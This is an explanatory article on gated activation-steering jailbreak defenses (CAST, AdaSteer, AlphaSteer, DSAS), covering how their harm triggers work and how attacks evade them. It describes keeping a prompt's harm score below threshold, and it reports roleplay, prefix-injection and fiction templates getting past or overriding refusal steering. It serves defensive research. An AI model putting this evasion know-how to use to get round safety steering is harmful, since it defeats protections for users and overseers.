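# Evading the harm trigger of conditional activation steering defenses

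## What is gated steering, and why add a trigger?

Gated steering, also called conditional steering, is a defense for chat models, which are language models trained to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A user can sometimes get around this training by disguising a harmful request, and researchers call such an input a jailbreak. To catch jailbreaks, a few added lines of code read the model's internal numbers while it processes a prompt and compute from them a score for how harmful the prompt looks. If the score is above a threshold, the code changes the internal numbers so that the model refuses, and otherwise it does nothing. The trigger is this comparison between the score and the threshold.

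### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it to them. The attention part of each layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another part works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

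Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so each token has something like a running total, called the residual stream, which starts with the token itself and collects every layer's contribution. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the sizes of the models it used: Qwen 1.5 Chat with 1.8 billion learned parameters has 24 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers.

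Two features of this design matter for the defense. First, attention carries information forward, so the activations at the end of a prompt reflect the whole prompt, and a program can infer much of what the user asked from them. Second, every later layer works from the same running total, so changing an activation halfway up the stack affects every layer above it. Activation steering uses the second feature to change a model's behavior. It adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the learned parameters unchanged.

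### How to make a refusal vector

The usual recipe needs nothing more than averages and a subtraction. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and record the activation at a fixed layer and token position. Do the same with harmless prompts. Average each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmless-looking alternative's opposite, the harmful one. With activations of only three numbers and two prompts of each kind, the sum looks like this:

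| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt A | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful prompt B | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Harmful average | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless prompt C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless prompt D | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless average | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal vector (difference) | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The third number varies among the harmless prompts, but its average is the same in both sets, so it does not affect the result. The second number separates the two sets most clearly and dominates the result.

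 The refusal vector is, in short, the harmful average minus the harmless average.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) followed this recipe with 128 prompts of each kind. They computed a candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the user's instruction, and kept the best one, from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B.

Lee and colleagues extracted their refusal direction differently. They paired 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant reply, then took the direction along which the activations varied most across the resulting 10,000 pairs. Their method contrasts replies, whereas the averaging recipe contrasts harmful and harmless requests and so picks up whatever distinguishes the two. That may include more than refusal, since work that *Minionese* (2026) summarizes found separate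 directions for harmfulness and for refusal.

### One refusal direction, with qualifications

A direction is a vector whose length is ignored. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction on which refusal depended. When the researchers erased it from the activations, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, which shows that refusal needs this direction. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, so it is also enough to produce refusal.

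Later work has upheld this result but found that the direction is not unique. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. Any mixture of a cone's basis vectors with positive weights also controlled refusal. They also found directions where erasing one barely affected the others, which suggests that several mechanisms contribute to refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, also reported backup features that stay inactive until earlier features are suppressed.

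One direction also does not cover every kind of refusal. Models sometimes decline because a question is incomplete or because they do not know the answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety, with similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the best layer. That study matched its prompts closely for topic and wording, which may explain some of the difference.

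The most recent test, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), supports the original claim for safety refusals. It measured how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, and counted a success only if the reply stayed coherent. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one direction controlled safety refusals nearly as well as five, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions were not enough for refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything. Jailbreak defenses deal with safety refusals, so a single vector is a reasonable tool for them. The cones and backup features, however, are reasons to doubt that erasing or weakening that one direction disables every route to refusal.

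### Why not steer every input?

The steering formula is short:

h' = h + αv

Here h is an activation, v is the refusal vector, α is a number that sets the steering strength, and h' is the activation that the remaining layers receive. Lee and colleagues note that weak steering may do nothing and strong steering can make the output incoherent. Cheng and colleagues add the vector at every token position in both the prompt and the reply.

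The formula doesn't depend on what the user asked. Adding the refusal vector (1, 4, 0) with α = 1 to the harmless average from the table, (2, 2, 1), gives (3, 6, 1), which is exactly the harmful average. The later layers now receive what they would normally receive from a harmful prompt, so the model refuses. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the steered model declined to name two countries that use the euro.

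Changing the refusal direction does not solve the problem. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B along each of their 11 directions, on a test set balanced between harmful and harmless prompts. At strong settings, the model refused between 92% and 100% of harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% of harmless ones, so its decisions were right about half the time, as they had been before steering. The two rates also rose together at weaker settings. Wollschläger and colleagues got a better trade-off from their optimized vectors, with more harmful requests refused at any given level of over-refusal, but they still applied the same vector to every input.

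The trigger makes the push depend on the input:

h' = h + g · αv, where g = 1 if the harm score is above the threshold θ, and g = 0 otherwise

The harm score is a number computed from the activations. CAST, by Lee and colleagues, was an early example of gated steering. They tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the table shows the percentage that each model refused without steering, with steering on every input, and with the trigger.

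| Model | Harmful: none | Harmful: every input | Harmful: trigger | Harmless: none | Harmless: every input | Harmless: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
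| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

The trigger removes nearly all of the over-refusal that steering had caused, but in six of the seven models, refusals of harmful prompts also fell by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with steering every input. This is most likely because some harmful prompts scored on the wrong side of the threshold and were not steered, even though nobody had designed them to get past the trigger.

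The gate can also be gradual. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes steering for models that take images as well as text. Its intervention strengthens either refusal or acceptance, depending on how an activation aligns with the refusal direction.

### What counts as a successful evasion

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer despite the defense. Papers measure it differently, and the differences can matter. Cheng and colleagues count every completion that gets around refusal. Prakash and colleagues use a classifier that looks for harmful content, because a model with disturbed activations sometimes produces gibberish, which isn't a refusal but is useless to an attacker.

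The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs on which the trigger fires. It is close to the over-refusal rate, but the two can differ. OLMo SFT refused 5.2% of harmless prompts without steering, so it would still over-refuse even if the trigger never fired and the false-positive rate were zero. The trigger can also fire on a harmless prompt without causing a refusal if the push is too weak.

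An attack success rate also applies only to the attack tested. A defense may stop every jailbreak in a public collection simply because the jailbreaks predate it. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense, is a harder test because an attacker who knows about the trigger can target the harm score directly.

Such an attacker needs a single input that meets two conditions. Its harm score must stay below the threshold, so that the software does not change the activations. The model must also still answer the original request, so its training must not lead it to refuse, and the rewording must not turn the request into a different, harmless one.

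## How does the trigger decide?

An attacker who wants a low harm score has to know what the score measures, which differs between defenses. CAST compares an activation's direction with a stored vector, then either steers at full strength or does nothing. Three later methods, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and DSAS, vary the steering strength with the activation instead of switching it on or off.

### Two vectors from two sets of data

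CAST uses two vectors at each layer, a refusal vector v and a condition vector c. Lee and colleagues call v the behavior vector because the same method can induce other behaviors. The code uses c only for measuring and never adds it to an activation.

Both vectors come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. For the refusal vector, the researchers used the refusing and compliant openings described earlier and averaged the activations over only the opening's tokens. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each of the 45 kinds of harm in Sorry-Bench, a public test set for refusals. For contrast, they paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They averaged the activations over every token of each prompt, so each prompt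 became one point at each layer.

The calculation first subtracts the midpoint between the harmful and harmless averages from every point, which centers the points on zero. It then uses the direction of greatest spread as the vector for that layer.

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one always gives a vector that points from the first to the second. PCA may not, because it doesn't use the labels. It recovers the difference between harmful and harmless prompts only if that difference is the largest source of variation in the data. That is probably true when the two collections are this unlike each other, but the vector can then also pick up differences unrelated to harm. For example, tone and length separate one pair of prompts that Lee and colleagues print about as well as harm does. The harmful prompt is a rambling family anecdote that ends in a request for insults, and the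 harmless one asks for three reasons why robots matter in manufacturing.

### From an activation to a yes or no

CAST's formula is the gated steering formula with a particular score inside it:

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

proj_c h is the projection of the activation h onto c, the part of h that lies along c. It equals c multiplied by (h · c) / (c · c), where the dot product h · c is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. sim is the cosine similarity between h and this projection. The step function f corresponds to g in the earlier formula, with this similarity as the harm score.

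For an activation with two numbers, h = (3, 4), and a condition vector c = (1, 0), the projection of h onto c is (3, 0). The harm score is the cosine between h and this projection. Their dot product, 9, divided by the product of their lengths, 5 × 3, gives 0.6, so the trigger fires if θ is 0.5.

Now take h = (−3, 4), which points the opposite way along c. Its projection is (−3, 0) and the cosine is again 0.6. Comparing an activation with its own projection removes the minus sign, so the score measures how much of the activation lies on the line through c without recording which end of the line it is on. (In practice Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through tanh, a function that squeezes large numbers toward 1 or −1 and leaves small ones almost unchanged.)

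This helps explain why the direction of CAST's comparison differs between models. Of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tested for harmful prompts, four start steering when the similarity is above the threshold and three when it is below. The PCA step subtracts the midpoint of the data, but the formula for the check doesn't, so every activation still includes the midpoint's component along c. Harmful prompts may increase or reduce that component, and if they reduce it, a low similarity indicates harm.

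Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with 8 billion parameters that Nous Research trained from Llama 3, is one of the three. It works like this:

1. The prompt passes through the first layers of the model, and at layer 7 the code computes the similarity.
2. If the similarity is under 0.048, the trigger fires.
3. The code then adds refusal vectors at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24, with a strength of 1.7, and goes on adding them for every token of the reply.

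The check runs once, on the prompt. An automatic search over the training prompts sets its layer, threshold and direction of comparison. A threshold similarity of 0.048 is an angle of about 87 degrees, so activations on both sides of it are almost at right angles to the line the trigger compares them with. Useful thresholds also differ between models. They lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, while the harm check for Zephyr, another of the seven models, worked best between 0.4 and 0.6.

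The trigger gives a yes or no answer, so it can be used in logical rules. Reversing the comparison makes the trigger fire on the prompts it used to ignore. Lee and colleagues used this to confine a model to a single topic. With a condition vector for health questions, for example, the model refuses everything that isn't about health. This also worked on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. Confining the model worked better for hate speech than for legal questions, apparently because hate speech is less like the other categories. Several condition vectors can also share one refusal vector, so that a match with any of them starts the steering.

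### How well did the switch sort prompts?

On Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised refusals from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. The model refused 441 of the 450 harmful prompts with steering on every input, but only 375 with the trigger. If steering has the same effect in both runs, the trigger failed to fire on at least 66 harmful prompts, about one in seven.

The refusal rates may be slightly too high, because Lee and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if a classifier labels it as one or if it contains any phrase from a list. The list includes "sorry" and "i cannot", but also "illegal", "harmful" and "violence". A reply that did what the user asked but added that it was illegal would therefore count as a refusal, with or without steering.

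A larger limitation is that Lee and colleagues report no test on jailbreaks. Their test prompts were held out, but they came from Sorry-Bench and Alpaca, the same two collections used to build the condition vector. A high score therefore shows that the trigger can distinguish those two collections, but not whether it still works when someone disguises a request.

Two teams that built rival defenses have since run CAST against jailbreaks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, and Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, each used seven published attack methods, six of them the same, on the same three chat models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed, averaged over the seven methods. (The averages come from the separate figures for each method, since a few of the printed averages don't match them.)

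| Model | Zhao: no defense | Zhao: CAST | Zhao: AdaSteer | Sheng: no defense | Sheng: CAST | Sheng: AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 63.4 | 91.9 | 49.4 | 83.1 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.4 | 42.0 | 91.7 | 20.6 | 67.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 | 34.1 | 85.9 | 24.7 | 73.0 | 98.1 |

The two sets of results for CAST differ widely. On Qwen, it added less than one percentage point in Zhao and colleagues' test and 47 in Sheng and colleagues'. Some of the gap must come from the attacks, because undefended Qwen also performed very differently in the two tests. The rest probably comes from how each team set up CAST's vectors and threshold.

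With Sheng and colleagues' version of CAST on, all three models scored 0% on two sets of math problems. Llama had scored 45% and 81% without it. They conclude that the trigger misclassified the math problems as harmful and made the models refuse. That may be right, but it can't be the whole explanation for Llama, which still solved 65% of the easier problems when Sheng and colleagues added their own refusal vector to every prompt. Either CAST's refusal vector did far more damage than theirs, or something else had gone wrong in the setup. They report accuracy but not how often the trigger fired, so we can't tell which from their results.

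There is clearer evidence of triggers going wrong in Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, who also propose a rival method. They built separate CAST triggers for five kinds of harmful request on six models, with prompts from Lee and colleagues' own data. For requests about crime, three Llama models gave three different outcomes:

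- On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST worked as intended. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 42.2% to 81.8%, and the model refused only 1.8% of harmless ones.
- On Llama 3.2 3B, the trigger seems to have missed most of its targets. Harmful refusals reached 41.2%, when steering every input gave 75.2%.
- On Llama 3.2 1B, the model refused 65.4% of harmful prompts and 48.6% of harmless ones. Those are exactly the figures for steering every input, so the trigger was almost certainly firing on everything.

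All of these re-tests come from people promoting a competing method, who had little reason to spend long tuning CAST. Even so, the trigger ranged from accurate to permanently on within one family of models and one kind of request, so it depends heavily on its settings, as Lee and colleagues themselves warn.

### Strength from two positions

Zhao and colleagues object to the fixed strength. Jailbreaks differ in how far they move an activation away from refusal, so a push that is strong enough for one is too weak for another. AdaSteer therefore computes the strength afresh for each input, and it uses two strengths instead of one:

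h' = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

The first term pushes toward refusal and the second toward compliance. The strength of each depends on where the input's activation lies relative to a fixed point m, the average activation of harmful requests that the model answered. The direction d_r runs from m to the average activation of harmful requests that the model refused. Zhao and colleagues call this the rejection direction, their version of the refusal direction. The direction d_h runs from m to the average activation of harmless requests that the model answered. They call this the harmfulness direction, although it points toward harmless requests. All the averages use activations at the last token of the prompt.

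The position of an activation along each direction is a dot product, and each strength is a straight-line function of a position:

p_r = (h − m) · d_r, and λ_r = w_r p_r + b_r

p_h = (h − m) · d_h, and λ_c = w_c p_h + b_c

(Zhao and colleagues call the fit a logistic regression, but the equations they give are straight lines.)

To find w_r and b_r, they took harmful requests that the model had answered and increased the push until the model refused. The strength needed was almost linear in the position p_r, with inputs further from refusal needing a stronger push. They named this pattern the Rejection Law. If w_r is −0.5 and b_r is 1, an input at the starting point gets a strength of 1, and an input two units further from refusal gets a strength of 2.

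The Rejection Law isn't enough by itself, because some harmless prompts also lie far from refusal and would get a strong, unnecessary push toward refusal. The defense therefore uses a second direction. According to the Harmfulness Law, jailbreaks lie further toward the harmful side than harmless prompts do, even when the model would answer both. So the further an input lies toward the harmless side, the more strongly the defense pushes it toward compliance. To set the strength of this push, Zhao and colleagues fitted a line on harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused, recording how strong a push it took to get an answer.

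The formula for the compliance vector has a consequence that is easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues define it as v_c = d_r (d_r · d_h). The part in brackets is a single number, so v_c is just a multiple of the refusal direction. The whole method then reduces to

h' = h + (λ_r + kλ_c) d_r, where k = d_r · d_h

AdaSteer measures an input along two directions but steers it along only one. The two measurements contribute opposing terms to the steering strength. The method runs on every input, so a harmless prompt goes unsteered only if these terms roughly cancel.

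The cancellation seems to work fairly well. On two sets of harmless prompts that look alarming, Llama answered 97.9% with AdaSteer and 94.4% without it, and Gemma also answered more with it. Qwen answered fewer, 91.1% instead of 95.0%. The quality of ordinary replies hardly changed for any of the three models.

The comparison with CAST in the table above isn't quite even, however, because Zhao and colleagues adjusted their lines on a small set of jailbreaks, while Lee and colleagues' recipe for CAST uses none. The jailbreaks used for the adjustment didn't overlap with those in the test.

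### One matrix for measuring and steering

AlphaSteer replaces both the score and the refusal vector with a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another:

h' = h + λΔh

Here Δ is the matrix and λ is a fixed strength. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ to make Δh zero for a harmless activation h, so that nothing changes, and equal to the refusal vector r for a malicious one.

They deal with the harmless requirement first. Put the activations of many harmless prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. The null space of H_b is the set of directions in which none of these activations has any component. If Δ responds only to those directions, it gives zero for every harmless activation in the set. Sheng and colleagues enforce this by writing Δ = MP, where P is a matrix that deletes everything outside the null space and M is free to vary. They then choose M so that malicious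 activations H_m come out as close as possible to r:

minimize ‖MPH_m − R‖ + a‖MP‖

Every column of R is the same vector r. The second term keeps the numbers in the matrix small so that it doesn't fit the training prompts too closely. The problem has an exact solution that a computer can calculate directly, and the whole procedure took 90 seconds on Llama.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the second coordinate of every harmless activation is zero, as in (5, 0) and (2, 0). Malicious activations look like (3, 2), and the refusal vector r is (1, 4). The null space is the second coordinate, and the matrix that multiplies this coordinate by (0.5, 2) meets both requirements. It turns (5, 0) into (0, 0) and (3, 2) into (1, 4). It turns an activation in between, (3, 1), into (0.5, 2), which is half of r.

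In this example the output is always some multiple of r, and the same is true in general. The exact solution for M begins with R, and every column of R is r, so whatever activation goes in, only a multiple of r can come out. AlphaSteer's formula is therefore equivalent to

h' = h + λ(w · h) r

for some fixed vector w. The matrix may have millions of entries, but it does the work of a simple linear probe, w · h, whose output sets the strength of an ordinary refusal vector. What sets it apart from CAST is that there is no threshold, and that the probe has to stay near zero on harmless prompts. Nothing in the formula stops the score from going below zero, in which case the push would point away from refusal.

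The guarantee for harmless prompts is also only approximate. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, and an activation in Llama has only 4,096 dimensions, so there is usually no direction in which every activation is exactly zero. They therefore treat the directions in which harmless activations are weakest, typically 60% of the total, as the null space. Harmless prompts still have small components in those directions, and prompts unlike the 14,000 could have larger ones.

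Sheng and colleagues also tested their refusal vector without the matrix. This test isolates the effect of the gating better than any comparison with CAST. When they added the vector to every prompt, it stopped all seven attacks on Llama completely, but the model answered only 4.0% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. With the matrix, the defense stopped 92.7% of attacks and the model answered 91.2% of the XSTest questions, compared with 92.4% without any defense.

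With AlphaSteer, math scores stayed within three percentage points of the undefended models' scores, whereas CAST had scored zero. But AlphaSteer's harmless training prompts included 900 math problems, so the math test resembled its training data. Of the 2,000 malicious training prompts, 1,000 came from a collection of jailbreaks. Sheng and colleagues removed the seven attack methods used in the test and checked for overlapping text, which makes memorization unlikely. The result is still stronger evidence about new disguises of a familiar kind than about a disguise designed to evade the matrix.

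### A separate strength for every token

CAST makes one decision for the whole prompt. In DSAS, by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, each token has its own strength at each layer:

h' = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

T(h) is what the activation would become under some existing steering method, and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that mixes the original with the steered version. If T simply adds a vector, so that T(h) = h + αv, the formula becomes

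h' = h + g(h) · αv

This is the ordinary gated steering formula, except that g can now take any value in between. It comes from a probe, with one set of weights u and one offset b for each layer:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u · h + b))

The probe's output is close to 0 when u · h + b is very negative, exactly 0.5 when it is zero, and close to 1 when it is very positive. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the probe to tell unwanted text from neutral text, using only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences in their main experiment. They train on each sentence's average activation, because no one has labeled which words make it toxic, and then apply the probe to single tokens. An innocent-looking word at the start of a toxic sentence can therefore get a weak push while a later word gets a strong one. The probe runs on the tokens of both the prompt and the reply.

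One demonstration of DSAS uses bananas as a stand-in for harmful content. A model steered away from bananas received the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With plain steering, the story turned into remarks about computer code. With DSAS, at twice the overall strength, the story still included the old man, his forest and his children. When the prompt was about a monkey that eats bananas, the continuation switched to cheese or apples.

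The main experiment measured toxicity, not refusal, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The table gives the toxicity of the models' text as a percentage. Each method used its best setting among those that kept the loss of general ability within the same limits.

| Model | No steering | Plain vector | Plain vector with DSAS | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
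| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 16.3 |

DSAS improved on the plain vector in every model, but its lead over CAST is less secure. With a different underlying steering method, DSAS left more toxicity than CAST did on both Qwen models. The setup also didn't favor AlphaSteer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer's large matrix overfits when examples are scarce, which is the case DSAS is meant for.

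### A hard edge or a slope

| | What it reads | Where it reads | How much it steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Similarity to one condition vector | One layer, once, on the prompt | All or nothing |
| AdaSteer | Positions along the refusal and harmfulness directions | Directions taken from the last token of the prompt | Two straight-line strengths that compete |
| AlphaSteer | A linear score that is near zero on harmless prompts | Several middle layers | In proportion to the score |
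| DSAS | The output of a probe | Each steered layer, at every token | Any fraction between 0 and 1 |

For an attacker, on/off and graded triggers differ mainly near the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a similarity of 0.047 brings the full push and a similarity of 0.049 brings none, so a tiny change to the input can remove the push as completely as a large one. With the graded trigger in DSAS, the strength only drops from 0.52 to 0.48 if the probe's input u · h + b falls from 0.1 to −0.1.

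This advantage disappears at lower scores. At −4 the steering strength is under 0.02, which is effectively no steering. AlphaSteer's steering also shrinks to zero as w · h approaches zero. An attacker has to move the score further to evade a graded trigger than to get below CAST's threshold, but if the score moves far enough, the model is just as undefended.

None of these papers isolates the effect of the slope. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer beat CAST on jailbreaks, but they also differ from it in their training data, their refusal vectors and the layers they steer. A fair test would keep these fixed and replace only the step function.

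## What does the defense do when the trigger does not fire?

A defense with an on/off trigger does nothing when the trigger does not fire. Below the threshold, g in the gated steering formula is 0, so h' = h. Every later layer receives the same numbers as it would with no defense installed, and the reply depends entirely on the model's own training.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built a gated defense for RWKV-6, a language model that uses recurrence instead of attention. The trigger fired on every plain harmful prompt, but it never fired when they put harmful requests inside a widely used public roleplay template, which nobody had designed to evade this trigger. The replies to those requests were identical with the defense on or off, and the model answered 19% of them. When the researchers added the refusal vector to every prompt regardless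 of the trigger, the figure fell to 8%.

The model can still refuse a request that the trigger misses, as RWKV-6 mostly did here. But those refusals come from its training, so it would have made them without the defense.

The defense also leaves the model's behavior unchanged on harmless prompts that do not fire the trigger. RWKV-6 refused 32% of 100 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts both with and without the defense, because the trigger fired on none of them.

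### Two ways for an attack to succeed

A harmful request can get past gated steering in two ways. Either the trigger misses it and the unsteered model answers, or the trigger catches it and the steered model answers anyway. No request can do both, so the two shares add up to the attack success rate:

attack success rate = missed and answered + caught but answered

Let m be the share of harmful requests that the trigger misses, a the share of missed requests that the model answers, and s the share of caught requests that it answers despite the steering. Then

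attack success rate = m · a + (1 − m) · s

The natural comparison is detect-then-refuse, which uses the same trigger but returns a fixed message, such as "I can't help with that", when it fires. It also does nothing to requests the trigger misses, so m · a stays the same. The fixed message never contains a harmful answer, so s is zero.

In an invented example with 100 harmful requests, the trigger misses 10, and the unsteered model answers 8 of those. The trigger catches the other 90, and the steered model answers 4 of them.

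| | Requests | Answered with gated steering | Answered with detect-then-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger does not fire | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Trigger fires | 90 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 8 |

The attack success rate is 12% with gated steering and 8% with detect-then-refuse. With the same trigger, gated steering can at best match detect-then-refuse on this measure, which happens when the steered model answers none of the requests the trigger catches.

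The same is true of each individual input. An input that gets past detect-then-refuse must score below the threshold and get an answer from the unsteered model, and any such input also gets past gated steering. So the ranking holds even if an attacker designs different inputs for each defense. Against gated steering, the attacker can also try to get an answer despite setting off the trigger.

The split lets us estimate misses from published results that don't report how often the trigger fired. Steering every prompt shows how many requests succeed despite the steering. If more succeed when only the prompts that fire the trigger are steered, the extra ones must be misses. The estimate of at least 66 missed prompts for CAST on Hermes 2 Pro comes from applying this comparison to the results of Lee and colleagues.

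Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used CAST to reduce toxic text. They report that its trigger often never switched the steering on, which limited the reduction, especially on Gemma 2 2B. The best trigger that CAST's search could find for that model had an F1-score of only 73%. (The F1-score combines the share of targets that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

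### Why a stronger refusal vector doesn't help

The steering strength α appears in the formula only in the term g · αv, so increasing it has no effect when g is 0. In the invented example, even a perfect refusal vector would only reduce attack success from 12% to 8%. Getting below 8% would require a better probe, a lower threshold or a model trained to refuse more often without steering.

Stronger steering doesn't reliably stop even the requests that the trigger catches. Bosco and Srinivasan varied the steering strength on Mistral 7B, using a published jailbreak called prefix injection, which is meant to make the model open its reply with words of agreement. Without a defense, the jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests. The trigger fired on every harmful prompt, so all the successes in this table are requests that the model answered even though the trigger caught them.

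| Steering strength α | Attack success rate (%) | Coherent replies to harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 88 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 39 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 15 | 100 |
| 3.0 | 78 | 89 |
| 4.0 | 87 | 40 |

The defense works best at a strength of 2 and is much worse at 3, where the automated judge counted 78 of the 100 replies as harmful. Some of the increase in harmful replies is gibberish that the judge misclassified, but gibberish can't explain most of it. Only 11 of the 100 replies failed the coherence check, so at least 67 of the 78 were readable.

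### A gate with separate directions for probe and steering

Bosco and Srinivasan worked mostly on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which condenses earlier tokens into a running summary and updates it at each new token. They wanted to know whether refusal works the same way in such models as in transformers, the standard attention-based design. They used the gate to test whether they had found the right direction, and they say explicitly that it isn't a contribution to defense.

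The gate works like this:

1. A linear probe reads the prompt at one layer. Its input is the update that the layer is about to add to the residual stream, averaged over the prompt's tokens.
2. The probe turns this average into a probability that the prompt is harmful. If the probability is above 0.5, the trigger fires.
3. The code then adds a refusal vector at eight layers for the whole reply.

Bosco and Srinivasan used separate directions for the probe and the refusal vector because the probe's direction detects harm well but doesn't produce refusals when added to the model's activations. The probe was trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. Some of the harmless prompts were in jailbreak templates, so that the template alone wouldn't trigger the probe. The refusal vector was computed with the usual averaging method, using everyday instructions as the harmless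 prompts.

They tested the gate on 200 harmful requests in each of three published jailbreak templates: prefix injection, roleplay as a persona, and a fictional setting. None of the templates was designed with the defense in mind. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless prompts that sound alarming. The figures are percentages.

| Defense on Falcon-Mamba | Prefix injection | Roleplay | Fiction | Over-refusal |
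|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 12.0 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 5.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 86.0 |
| Refusal vector with trigger | 5.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 12.0 |

The result for prefix injection is stable. Over three repeats with newly drawn prompts, attack success with the gate averaged 3.3%.

Adding the trigger removed all of the extra over-refusal without raising the attack success rate. The over-refusal result looks better than it should, though, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the probe's training data. Bosco and Srinivasan themselves call this a weak test.

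Attack success is the same with and without the trigger because the probe fired on every harmful prompt in a template. The remaining 5%, 30% and 16.5% are therefore all requests that the model answered even though the trigger fired, and a detect-then-refuse defense would have stopped them all.

Roleplay prompts can get a model to answer despite the steering. Of the 200 steered replies, 169 opened with a disclaimer that looked like a refusal, compared with 13 without steering. Some then went on to give a harmful answer, and 28 explicitly switched from disclaimer to compliance. The refusal vector changed how the replies began, but the persona in the prompt could still lead the model to comply later in the reply.

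On Mistral, the steering made roleplay attacks more successful, which a fixed refusal can't do. The trigger fired on every harmful prompt, but attack success still rose from 63.5% without the defense to 78.0% with it.

### The tie with detect-then-refuse

Bosco and Srinivasan also compared the gate with detect-then-refuse directly, using the same probe and threshold for both. Attack success was 0% with either defense. On OR-Bench-hard, a difficult set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, they got these results:

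- Without a defense, the model refused 32.5% of the prompts.
- With the gate, it refused 46.3%.
- With detect-then-refuse, the figure was 47.5%.

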